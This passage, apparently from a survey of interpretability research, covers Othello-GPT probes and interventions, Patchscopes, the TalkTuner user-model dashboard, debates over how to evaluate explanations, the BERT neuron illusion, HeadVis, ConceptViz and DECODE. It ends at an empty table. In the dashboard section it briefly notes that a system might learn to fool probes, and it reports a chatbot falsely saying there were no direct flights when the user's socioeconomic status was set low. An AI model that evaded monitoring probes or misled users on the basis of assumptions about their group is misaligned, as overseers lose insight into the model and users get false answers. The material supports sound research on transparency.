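In the gender study, the researchers copied activations without needing to know what they represented. To change something specific that a network represents, they would first have to read it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) read and changed what a network represented, using one small enough to check. Viégas and Wattenberg, who had founded PAIR and were by then at Harvard, co-wrote the paper.

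The network, Othello-GPT, learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the current colour of the discs, and a disc can change colour many times during a game.

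The team trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it a board or the rules. Each game was a list of moves such as "C5", written in a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Training reduced the share of top predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%.

It could not have done this just by memorizing games. The team trained another version without any games that open at C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

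The team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations, to test whether the network kept track of the board. A baseline that always guesses "empty" is wrong about half the time.

| Probe | Lowest error, untrained network | Lowest error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (one hidden layer) | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a control for what a probe can do by itself, as in the AlphaZero study. The nonlinear probe did barely better than the linear one on that network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

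They then tried to change the represented board, for example by turning a white disc at E6 black.

1. They ran the network on a game and applied the probe to the activations at the latest move.

2. They computed the loss L, which measures how far the probe's reading was from the altered board.

3. They changed the activations x in small steps to reduce the loss, while all the weights stayed fixed:

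 new x = x − α ∂L/∂x, where α is the step size.

4. They let the network compute its next layer and repeated the change there, because later layers also receive information about the old board.

5. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Feature visualization uses gradients similarly, but to change the pixels of an image. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, the team took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves they included and the legal moves they left out. Across 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors after the intervention and 2.68 without it.

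In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A network that depended on similar games it had seen would have had none to draw on in these cases. If moving the activations had only damaged the network's predictions or changed them at random, it would not have produced the right set of legal moves so consistently.

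The team used the intervention to explain single predictions. For each square, they changed the disc the model represented there, measured how much the probability of the predicted move fell, and coloured the board by the result. They called this a latent saliency map and described it as a generalization of TCAV. An ordinary saliency map would have scored the earlier moves in the list, which is harder for a player to interpret than a board.

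For the network trained on random games, which had learned only the rules, the map highlighted almost exactly the discs that made the move legal. For a version trained on championship games, the map also highlighted many other squares, which makes sense if good moves depend on the whole position.

### Mine and yours

The conclusion that the model represented the board nonlinearly depended on how the discs were labeled for the probes. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe identified these labels with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for a linear probe for black and white.

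To see the difference in a simplified case, suppose the network stores two numbers, m and t. m is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. t is +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

| About to move | Disc belongs to | m | t | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | That player | +1 | +1 | Black |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | Black |
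| Black | Opponent | −1 | +1 | White |
| White | That player | +1 | −1 | White |

A linear probe for colour needs numbers a, b and c that make am + bt + c positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Adding the expressions for the two black rows gives 2c, so c would have to be positive. Adding those for the two white rows also gives 2c, so c would have to be negative. Since c can't be both, no linear probe can work. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, which gives +1 for black and −1 for white.

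Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was therefore reading real information, but it was probably doing the last step of the calculation itself. In hindsight, the network's encoding is the sensible one, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues took this as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

They added that whether a representation is linear can be a matter of interpretation. Wattenberg contributed the analogy of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. That neuron can be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law.

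The linear code made the intervention much simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, the team added one vector to the activations at each layer:

new x = x + αv, where v is the "mine" direction for that square.

This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. The approach could also remove a disc from the represented board, with 0.02 errors compared with 0.11.

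The linear representation also helped with reverse-engineering. A transformer's running activations are the sum of what its earlier parts have added, so researchers can work out how much each part contributed to a linear direction. Nanda and colleagues used this to explain how the network computes which squares are empty. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares have been played. A probe for whether a square was empty was 76.8% accurate on the activations before these heads and 98.9% accurate after them.

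The board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are left, a simpler rule might be enough to find the legal ones. Editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, so the network may use the board and a shortcut together.

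The Othello result doesn't show that a chatbot has a similar representation of anything, because the game has exact rules and a small board, and the network learned nothing else. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests several other language models with new probing methods, but on the same game.

### Patchscopes

Probes, like TCAV, are limited to properties that a researcher has thought of. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), a Google method whose code PAIR hosts, instead uses a language model to put its own activations into words. It patches the activation for a word in one prompt into a second prompt that asks for a description. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", activations from the first two layers of one model produced "Country in the United Kingdom". Layer 5 produced the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and layer 6 produced Diana herself,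 so the model appeared to assemble the name gradually. Without any training, the method was significantly more accurate than a linear probe on six of 12 tasks, such as naming a company's chief executive, and significantly worse on one. The comparison favored Patchscopes, which got credit if the answer appeared anywhere in up to 20 tokens for at least one choice of target layer, whereas the probe had a single guess. The model may also add facts that were not in the patched activation. If an activation for "France" leads to "Paris", the activation might have contained the capital, or only enough information for later layers to retrieve it.

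### A model's model of its user

These methods were for researchers, but *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) proposed showing their results to everyone who talks to a chatbot. Viégas and Wattenberg argued that an AI system should have instruments that show its internal state, just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. They cited Othello-GPT and TCAV among their reasons for thinking that networks contain states worth showing.

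They expected two parts of that state to matter in almost any system. The user model is what the network internally represents about the person using it, such as their age or attitude. The system model is the network's model of itself. They defined this loosely as any feature connected with the system's overall behaviour, such as whether it is writing fiction or fact, and said it need not involve consciousness.

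The idea came from a conversation in Portuguese, which often requires speakers to choose a gender for the person they address. Viégas asked ChatGPT what to wear to a formal event, and it used masculine forms. When she suggested a dress, it switched to feminine forms. Viégas and Wattenberg pointed out that word statistics alone could produce this, and called their essay tentative and untested. They had not yet found specific evidence of a user model or a system model in any large system.

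Their group at Harvard then built TalkTuner, a prototype chatbot based on one of Meta's open Llama models, and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2024). A panel beside the conversation shows the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

1. The team had language models play users with known attributes, which produced a collection of labelled conversations.

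2. They ran the chatbot on these conversations and trained linear probes on its activations. There is a probe for each value of an attribute, such as "child", "adolescent", "adult" and "older adult".

3. During a real conversation, the panel shows the probes' current readings and how confident they are. The readings change as the user writes more.

4. If the user sets an attribute by hand, the system adds the direction for that value to the chatbot's activations while it writes the reply. This is the same kind of vector addition that moved discs in Othello-GPT.

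The directions used for control come from a second set of probes, trained at a different point in the conversation from the probes that produce the readings.

The controls can change the factual claims in an answer as well as its tone. Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that a student asked an early version how to get from Boston to Hawaii. It offered direct and indirect flights when socioeconomic status was set high, but said there were no direct flights when status was set low. The second answer was false, whereas tailoring would have meant recommending the cheaper flight. A user who saw only one version would have had no reason to doubt it.

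### Nineteen users

Chen and colleagues had 19 people talk to the chatbot with the dashboard. They report that seeing its internal state helped participants notice biased behaviour and gave them a stronger sense of control. Seven participants mentioned greater transparency, according to Weaver's account, *Inside the Black Box* (2025), published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

Some participants felt validated when the dashboard showed that the chatbot's assumptions matched their lives, but others felt watched. One described "an uncomfortable element to thinking that AI is analyzing who I am". Another preferred to see the user model and adjust it, since it would exist anyway. The activations already carried the private information, but the dashboard adds to the privacy problem by extracting and labeling it. A company could do the same without showing users the result, and Weaver raises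 the possibility of using it for advertising.

The dashboard can reveal when a chatbot gives people different answers because of assumptions about their group, as in the Hawaii example. But its readings can also be stereotypes. Mentioning a transistor radio, for example, might move a user into the "older adult" category. At a 2025 workshop on the prototype, participants objected that some of the probes reflected stereotypes more than insight. They recommended using real conversations as well as synthetic ones, which is sensible because a language model playing an older person may produce a caricature.

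A study with 19 participants can show what kinds of reactions people have, but not how common those reactions are among the public. The participants also knew they were trying a research prototype, and they might pay less attention to a dashboard in a product they use every day.

Since the study, the founders have presented the dashboard as a general model for interpretability. In *AI Dashboard Design*, a December 2024 talk, Viégas argued that interpretability can make networks safer only if ordinary users can benefit from it as well as experts. In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) wrote that users don't need a full account of a network's internals, because a few important dimensions may give them useful transparency. They compared dashboards with speedometers, which make speed limits practical, and suggested that common measurements could lead to standards for AI systems.

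The 2025 article also warns that a readout might help someone push a chatbot towards harmful output, although the authors expect the benefits to outweigh this risk. A system might also learn to fool the probes. Some accurate readings might be better not shown, such as a coding assistant's low estimate of the user's skill, and the authors repeat their earlier concern about displaying gender.

### What a reading shows

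A probe may read something that the chatbot doesn't use. Suppose a 30-year-old who restores old radios sees that the dashboard rates them as an older adult. The dashboard would look the same whether the chatbot had misjudged the user's age or the probe had misread the chatbot. Talk of old radios could produce the reading even if the chatbot's answers didn't depend on age.

If the user sets the age to "adult" and the advice changes, the direction behind that control can affect what the chatbot writes. This is only indirect evidence that the chatbot was using what the panel displayed, because the panel's reading comes from a different probe and, as with the concept vectors added to Gemma 3, the control may change the model's activations more than ordinary text does.

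Two other interventions would test the reading more directly. A researcher could remove the reading by setting the activations to their average value along the reading probe's direction. If the advice stayed the same, the chatbot probably wasn't relying on that direction, unless other components made up for the loss. The researcher could also use patching, by writing two conversations that differ only in whether the user mentions an old radio or a new phone, then copying the value along the reading direction from one to the other. Any change in the advice would be the indirect effect of the reading, in the sense used in the gender-bias study, and the copied value would be one that a real conversation had produced.

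Othello-GPT is still a better test case than any chatbot, because the rules of the game determine exactly which predictions should change when a disc changes colour. No rule determines what a chatbot should tell an older adult about exercise. A change in the answer shows that the direction affects the output, but someone still has to judge whether the effect matches the label "age".

The other objection is that a dashboard may create unwarranted trust. Its four readings cover very little of what affects an answer. A user who sees their age and education displayed correctly might conclude that the chatbot understands them, and then believe a false answer about flights. Some participants in the 2025 workshop worried that such interfaces obscure a complex system by simplifying it.

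Viégas and Wattenberg expect dashboards to help people calibrate their trust. Their 2023 essay gives the example of a Tesla's screen, where nearby cars sometimes flicker between lanes while the driver waits at a light. The flicker is a useful reminder that the car's model of the road is imperfect. A dashboard reading that jumps from "child" to "adult" might have the same effect. This helps only when errors are visible, and a steady, plausible reading can still be wrong.

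An experiment could test which of these effects is stronger. Participants would see a dashboard with real readings, a dashboard with readings from another person's conversation, or no dashboard. They would then decide which of the chatbot's answers to rely on, including some that the experimenters know are false. If the real readings help, the people who see them should reject more of the false answers without rejecting more of the true ones. If readings from another person's conversation raise trust just as much, people are responding to the presence of a dashboard rather than to its readings.

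## Whether an explanation must help people or be true of the network

A dashboard with accurate readings may not help its users judge a chatbot's answers any better, and an inaccurate one may make them usefully sceptical. Interpretability researchers have long disagreed about whether to test an explanation for accuracy or for how well it helps people.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, whose members don't yet agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. They named three standards that researchers could use:

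- A benchmark scores a method on a fixed task. Researchers with a deep learning background often want one.
- A user study tests a method on people, as is common in human-computer interaction.
- A falsifiable claim, as in natural science, says something about a particular network that an experiment could show to be wrong.

Researchers could study the claim that the COVID-19 classifier relies on laterality markers in three ways. For a benchmark, they might plant markers in the training scans and score a saliency method by how much of its heatmap falls on them. In a user study, they might measure whether doctors who hear about the markers reject more of the classifier's false alarms. Researchers who treat the claim as natural science would predict what happens after swapping the markers, as DeGrave's group did, or after editing the neurons that supposedly detect them.

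### The argument for falsifiable claims

Olah and colleagues favoured the approach of natural science. Their argument has four steps:

1. A neural network is something to investigate, like an organism, so people can make true or false claims about it.
2. It is very hard to make reliably true claims about a whole network, or even to say precisely which claims would be interesting. This may be why researchers so often ask whether a method is useful rather than whether its results are true.
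3. Small circuits avoid this difficulty. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights.
4. With enough effort, researchers could break claims about a model's behaviour down into claims about circuits, which would then give the rest of interpretability a foundation.

Claims about a network can be true or false, but a true account may help nobody. A printout of the X-ray classifier's roughly seven million parameters is accurate and complete, but no radiologist could use it. Somebody has to choose which truths are worth stating, and that choice depends on what people want to know.

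The claim about small circuits is the strongest part of the argument. Olah and colleagues point out that if a circuit is small enough, predicting the effect of changing a weight is a matter of mathematics. For example, if a wheel detector has an activation of 10 and a researcher raises its weight into a car detector from 0.5 to 0.7, the car detector's input must rise by 2.

Whether the network then labels more photographs as cars depends on everything after the car detector. Olah and colleagues concede that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a model's behaviour, and they say only that the final step of the argument seems possible. Anthropic's attribution graphs later connected internal features to whole answers, but worked well on only a minority of prompts.

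Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that a falsifiable claim can still be weak. For example, the prediction that a network contains neurons that respond selectively to one feature could prove false, but confirming it would reveal little about whether the network needs those neurons. A better prediction is that switching off neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that switching off more selective neurons will reduce it more. Leavitt and Morcos would also test the rival hypothesis that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons. If it does, removing a direction for curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

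A neuron that people find easy to interpret may or may not matter to the network, so researchers have to test whether it does. Morcos and others found that neurons that respond very differently to different classes were no more important to an image classifier than neurons with no obvious preference. Leavitt and Morcos then trained networks with a penalty on this selectivity, and in some cases the networks performed better. In language models, though, another group found that switching off neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than switching off less selective ones.

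Leavitt and Morcos also warn about the "seductive allure of visualization" and cite *Zoom In* and Summit among studies of single neurons that rely on pictures or other qualitative evidence. That criticism is unfair to the work on curve detectors, which included a version of the circuit with weights set by hand, but it reasonably describes Summit's claim that the network represents a tench partly by the people holding the fish.

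### The case for testing explanations on people

Been Kim, who also led the work on TCAV, and Finale Doshi-Velez define interpretability in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) as the ability to explain something "in understandable terms to a human". By this definition, the printout of parameters explains nothing. They argue that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. Software that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because its task is well understood and errors do little harm. A clinical system might be designed to control patients' cholesterol without accounting for whether they will actually take the drugs. An explanation could let a doctor notice the omission, and showing it to doctors would test whether it does.

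Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three kinds of evaluation:

- Experts use the explanation in their real work, such as diagnosis. A good baseline is how much an explanation written by another person helps them. Doshi-Velez and Kim associate this kind of test with human-computer interaction and visualization research.
- Lay people do a simpler task. For example, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
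- Researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses, without involving people. This makes sense mainly when earlier human studies have shown that the stand-in is a good one.

The last point is a problem for many benchmarks. A sparse autoencoder can score well on sparsity and reconstruction even if no one has shown that these scores correspond to what people understand.

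Visualization researchers made a related case in a 2021 manifesto, *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Fostering Trust in AI*. Its sixteen signatories included Hendrik Strobelt, who had led the work on LSTMVis. They claimed that trust is not a technical problem, that it changes over time, that visualization cannot address all aspects of it, and that visualization is crucial to keeping people in control of AI. A person may trust a system because a friend recommended it, or distrust it because of a bad experience with another one. Residents can lose faith in tornado warnings after false alarms, even if forecasters had said a tornado was unlikely. An accurate account of the system's internals wouldn't necessarily change these reactions.

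In their manifesto, Beauxis-Aussalet, Behrisch and colleagues want people to adjust their trust to an appropriate level, not simply to trust more. They warn that a display explaining only part of a model, or only single decisions, can create unjustified trust.

Whether trust is "appropriate" depends on how often the classifier is right. If half of its flags are wrong, a doctor who feels confident in all of them trusts it too much, however satisfying the display. Researchers can discover this only if they know which flags were wrong. The manifesto is therefore a good argument for studying people, but not for accepting their satisfaction as the result.

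*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) frames the same disagreement in newer terms. It describes mechanistic interpretability as a kind of scientific realism, a search for the one true algorithm inside a network, and contrasts it with a pragmatic approach in which an explanation's value depends on its use in a specific task. An explanation can meet both standards. For example, an engineer who wants to edit a shortcut out of a network needs a true account of the neurons involved.

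### Passing one test and failing another

It is easy to construct an explanation that helps people but is false. Suppose an X-ray classifier flags dark films, and at one hospital these all come from an old machine whose operators always use a metal marker. Researchers tell study participants that the classifier flags scans with a metal marker, and the participants then predict its flags almost perfectly. The explanation is false, because painting over the marker doesn't change the flags, and it would stop being useful if the hospital switched to a different kind of marker.

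An explanation can also look right without being helpful or true. Leavitt and Morcos describe an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, including Kim, who replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones. Many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps, so the maps could not have revealed much about what the network had learned. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which does not use the model at all. People tend to notice edges, which may be why the maps had seemed sensible. In other studies, saliency maps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about images, and helped only weakly with an image classifier.

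Some explanations pass both kinds of test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that experts have chosen, then base their output on those concepts. When experts corrected the concepts in a model that assesses arthritis in knee X-rays, its predictions improved significantly. The explanation is true because of how the network is built, and useful because a doctor can correct it. But experts have to supply the concepts, which often don't transfer to another task or even another dataset.

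### An illusion in BERT

Researchers at Google, including PAIR's founders, found that an explanation can also seem true because of the particular text they test it on. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for sentences that strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top ones were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and opened with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each list suggested a different clear label for the neuron.

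To find out how common this was, the team used 624,712 sentences from four collections: the Quora questions, the question-answering passages from Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia and the novels. BERT turned each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and the team treated each position in the vector as a neuron. They also tried random directions, scoring each sentence by

score = e · v

where e is the sentence's vector and v is the direction.

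Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences. A set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten picked at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Neither found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
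| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The random sentences show that the annotators weren't imagining most of the patterns. But the random directions had clear patterns as often as the neurons did, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit in BERT. The patterns also changed with the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

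Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that each collection covers a narrow range of English. In a plot of the vectors, the collections formed separate clusters, and a simple linear classifier usually identified which collection a sentence came from. The highest-scoring sentences in two collections can therefore come from very different parts of the space.

Another explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Norway are on the Arctic coast, and those in Italy are in the Alps. The towns in each group have a lot in common, but "north" doesn't mean coastal or alpine. To test this explanation, the team measured how closely the distances among the top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The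 match was better for directions with a pattern (0.026) than for those without one (0.010). Both figures are low on a scale that runs to 1, so the result supports the explanation only modestly.

The last cause is the annotators. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 in 25.

The team still found evidence of meaningful directions in BERT. They divided the sentences in each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common words or word fragments appeared. In about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common as activation increased in all four collections, or steadily less common in all four. If the order of the groups were random and independent in each collection, this would happen in about one in 100 million pairs. The top ten sentences are a poor way to find such directions because each sentence involves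 many concepts at once.

They advise testing an interpretation on several datasets. This would have shown the flaw in any of the three labels for neuron 221, though a label that holds on four datasets could still fail on a fifth. The study covers sentence vectors from one layer of one model, with only an informal look at earlier layers. It doesn't show that neurons in other models lack stable meanings.

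In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that some methods that intervene on a direction in a network can also create interpretability illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues answer that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under the definition Makelov's group used, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov's group trained and evaluated the methods.

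Lee and colleagues think many current causal claims are still not falsifiable. An intervention on a feature often changes several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as an intervention on a different feature. The choice of text also matters. One feature for refusing requests, which researchers had identified from chats, failed to generalize to web text.

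They illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary translation model whose training data contains only male doctors and no other men. A neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el" in Spanish. Switching the neuron off would show that it controls the gender of the translation, but not whether it responds to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men. Only text that mentions one without the other, such as sentences about female doctors, can show which it responds to.

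### Attention heads on ordinary text

Attention heads can mislead researchers in the same way. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool from Anthropic that shows what a head does across a broad sample of text. The user picks a head from a scatter plot, browses passages where it attends strongly, and can see which sparse features led it to connect two tokens. The team found that a head's behaviour on the full range of text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

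One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was known to help work out the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also connected the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. The head's internal activations for the three behaviours formed separate clusters, so these are probably distinct functions. When the team tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the example passages nor the features had revealed.

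Another head was known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its top passages contained such a question. It seems to attend to whatever the context has marked as relevant so that the model can repeat it. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single function, but admit that they don't have a clear enough description to test against every example, so they don't yet have what *Zoom In* would call a falsifiable claim.

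One head attends mainly between places. It attended from the word "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in a list that wasn't European. The team guessed that the head attends to the place that doesn't belong, and wrote 185 sentences to test this. Each sentence listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, but one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

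The head's weights suggest that it works by suppressing attention from a country to its own cities. After the team subtracted the averages, a country's query vector had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the key vectors of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities.

This claim passed a test that it could easily have failed, but it still doesn't describe the head. Some of the head's top passages aren't about places, and others connect places in the same region. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia onto that word from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used other African countries instead, the median was 0.27. The suppression also occurred in this passage, but nobody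 could have seen it from the words alone.

Broad samples of text and controlled experiments thus each reveal things the other misses. The sample showed that the 98% result covers only part of what the head does, and the experiment revealed a rule that wasn't visible in the sample. The published cases cover four heads and don't measure how common such surprises are. Other researchers can look for more, since Neuronpedia's *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* announces a version with over 36,000 heads from 37 models. Anthropic has also released the code, although its *headvis* page describes it as a reference implementation that isn't maintained.

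### People checking machine-written explanations

Sparse autoencoders produce far more features than people can label, so researchers have language models write the explanations. Neuronpedia has a page for each feature, with passages that activate it, machine-written explanations and scores for how well those explanations fit. Two recent visual analytics systems use its data to involve people in the process again.

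*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a concept that the user wants to find in Google's Gemma 2 model. The system suggests a better wording for the search and shows which layers have features whose explanations are similar to the concept. The user then picks a feature from a map, studies its examples, and tests it by typing new text or changing its activation while the model generates output.

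In one scenario, a user searched for "plant" and found a feature in the fourth layer whose explanation mentioned plants and related topics. The system ranks example passages by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely their meaning matches the explanation. If the explanation is good, the two rankings should roughly agree. One passage, about a factory, activated the feature strongly but matched the explanation poorly, so the feature responded at least partly to the word "plant" and not only to vegetation.

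The user then had the model continue a sentence about a beautiful garden. Increasing the feature's activation led to more plants in the text, and decreasing it shifted the text towards surroundings and emotions. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, which a list of passages can't show. But plants are easy to add to a garden scene, so a prompt about a factory would have been a better test of which meaning the feature promotes.

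ConceptViz therefore combines a test of the network with a study of its users. Twelve computer science students spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to negative emotions and 20 minutes exploring a concept of their own. Their average rating for every part of the system was above 4 out of 5, and all said they would use it again. The study does not report how often their interpretations were right or whether they would have done worse with Neuronpedia alone. Its ratings and comments show that the students liked the system, but they do not meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard for showing that it helped them.

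Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, come closer to measuring that. Their system helps experts find which machine-written explanations are wrong and whether the explanation or the feature is at fault. They used 16,384 features from one layer of the larger Gemma 2 9B model. For each feature, three language models wrote an explanation, and automatic scores measured how well each explanation separated text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

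With no correct answers to compare against, the system relies partly on agreement among the three models. It splits each explanation into phrases, gives each model's phrases equal shares of a total weight of 1, and groups phrases with similar meanings. A group counts fully if all three models contributed, half if two did, and not at all if only one did. Suppose one model writes "maths terms", another writes "mathematical words" and "equations", and the last writes "school subjects". Only the first two phrases form a shared group, with weights of 1 and 0.5. The agreement score is

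½ × (1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.25

Agreement isn't truth, because the three models may share a bias. The experts therefore also see 20 passages for each feature, chosen to include weak activations as well as strong ones. They work in three stages:

1. They compare similar features in pairs and look for a single concept that the autoencoder has split arbitrarily. One feature responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had a feature of its own. Each explanation looked fine until an expert saw the two side by side.
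2. They judge whether the explanations match the passages.
3. If the explanations don't match, they decide why. The models may have missed a pattern in spelling or form, or one in topic or tone, or the passages may have nothing in common.

Nobody could label every feature by hand, so a classifier learns from an expert's labels and labels the rest. It also suggests which features the expert should look at next.

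Three experts each spent about two hours on the task and gave 138 to 168 labels. After the classifier had labelled the rest, they rated 45–51% of the features as well explained and 43–46% as noise with no coherent pattern. This result helps people decide what to fix, since better prompts for the explaining models wouldn't repair a noisy feature.

The labels' accuracy is less encouraging. The DECODE team built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had fully labelled by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the researchers relabelled these features without seeing the experts' labels. The team computed F1 scores and averaged them across the five categories, so rare categories counted as much as common ones.

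| Source of the labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| Each expert, including the classifier's labels | 0.37–0.41 |
| Each expert's own labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
| The classifier's labels only | 0.23–0.29 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts recognized 67–87% of the noisy features, compared with 10% for the automatic scores, which rated most of the rest as well explained. Human checking clearly helped here, but the combined score of 0.62 doesn't show that three experts can label 16,384 features reliably. At least one expert had labelled each feature in the reference set by hand, so the combined score didn't depend on the classifier. The classifier supplied all the labels for the other 16,151 features. It may do better on those, because the system had deliberately sent the experts difficult cases, but nobody has checked.

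The reference set also reflects one researcher's judgment, which Claude's written reasons may have influenced. The display affected one expert, who read the models' shared phrases before the passages. For a feature with the phrase "missing", the expert looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanation, then reversed the decision after noticing wording such as "citation omitted". The same thing happened with two other features. The two experts who read the passages first made no such reversals, and the team recommends that future systems show the evidence before the explanation.

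Another expert wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature responded, as ConceptViz users can. DECODE's experts could judge only whether an explanation fit 20 passages from one collection of text. The top sentences for BERT's neuron 221 had also fit a single explanation until the researchers used a different collection.

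## The people and venues that linked the two communities

Adam Pearce was one of the Google researchers who studied BERT's neuron 221. He later joined Anthropic and co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*. Careers like his, which span explainable AI and circuits-style interpretability, are the best evidence that people connected the two fields.

Co-authorship is stronger evidence of a link between the two communities than a shared employer or an acknowledgment, which may mean only that someone commented on a draft. Co-authors contributed to the same work, although those on a long author list may have contributed very unequally.

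### PAIR's place in Google

Viégas and Wattenberg made visualizations for the public long before they studied neural networks. According to his biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Wattenberg has a doctorate in mathematics, worked on early interactive journalism at Dow Jones, and led IBM's Visual Communication Lab with Viégas. The lab created Many Eyes, a public platform for visualization. The two then founded a visualization studio and later moved to Google.

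Members of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, announced PAIR in 2017. Engadget's *Google’s ‘PAIR’ project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017) reported that it had 12 full-time staff. Two visiting professors, Brendan Meade of Harvard and Hal Abelson of MIT, worked with PAIR on science and education. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who later co-wrote *Zoom In*, were also at Google Brain that year.

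When PAIR's founders gave the closing talk at IEEE VIS in 2021, they were professors at Harvard as well as leaders of PAIR, according to IEEE VIS's *Capstone Speakers*. Two years later, PAIR's new co-leads, Dixon and Terry (2023), wrote in *Responsible AI at Google Research* that the group was part of a Google Research team for responsible AI and human-centred technology. Wattenberg, one of the founders, describes himself as a part-time member of PAIR, which he now places in Google DeepMind. The other founder, Viégas, is a principal scientist at Google, according to the Kempner Institute's *Fernanda Viégas* page.

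PAIR's founders worked on internal representations at Harvard, but that work doesn't show that Google's group did the same, which affects how much credit PAIR deserves. TalkTuner came from the founders' Harvard lab, and they were already at Harvard when they co-wrote the Othello-GPT study. Wattenberg also contributed to *Toy Models of Superposition* as a Harvard professor.

Dixon and Terry's overview of PAIR in 2023 mostly covers work such as helping people write prompts, documenting datasets, and building classifiers from as few as 80 examples. It includes LIT and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, but no attempt to reverse-engineer a network. PAIR did, however, continue some work on model internals, including Patchscopes a year later.

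### Nine careers

The table lists nine researchers who worked both on explanations or tools for people and on the internals of neural networks. The last column gives each researcher's closest tie to Olah and the others who developed circuits-style interpretability.

| Researcher | Explanations and tools | Internals | Closest tie to circuits researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
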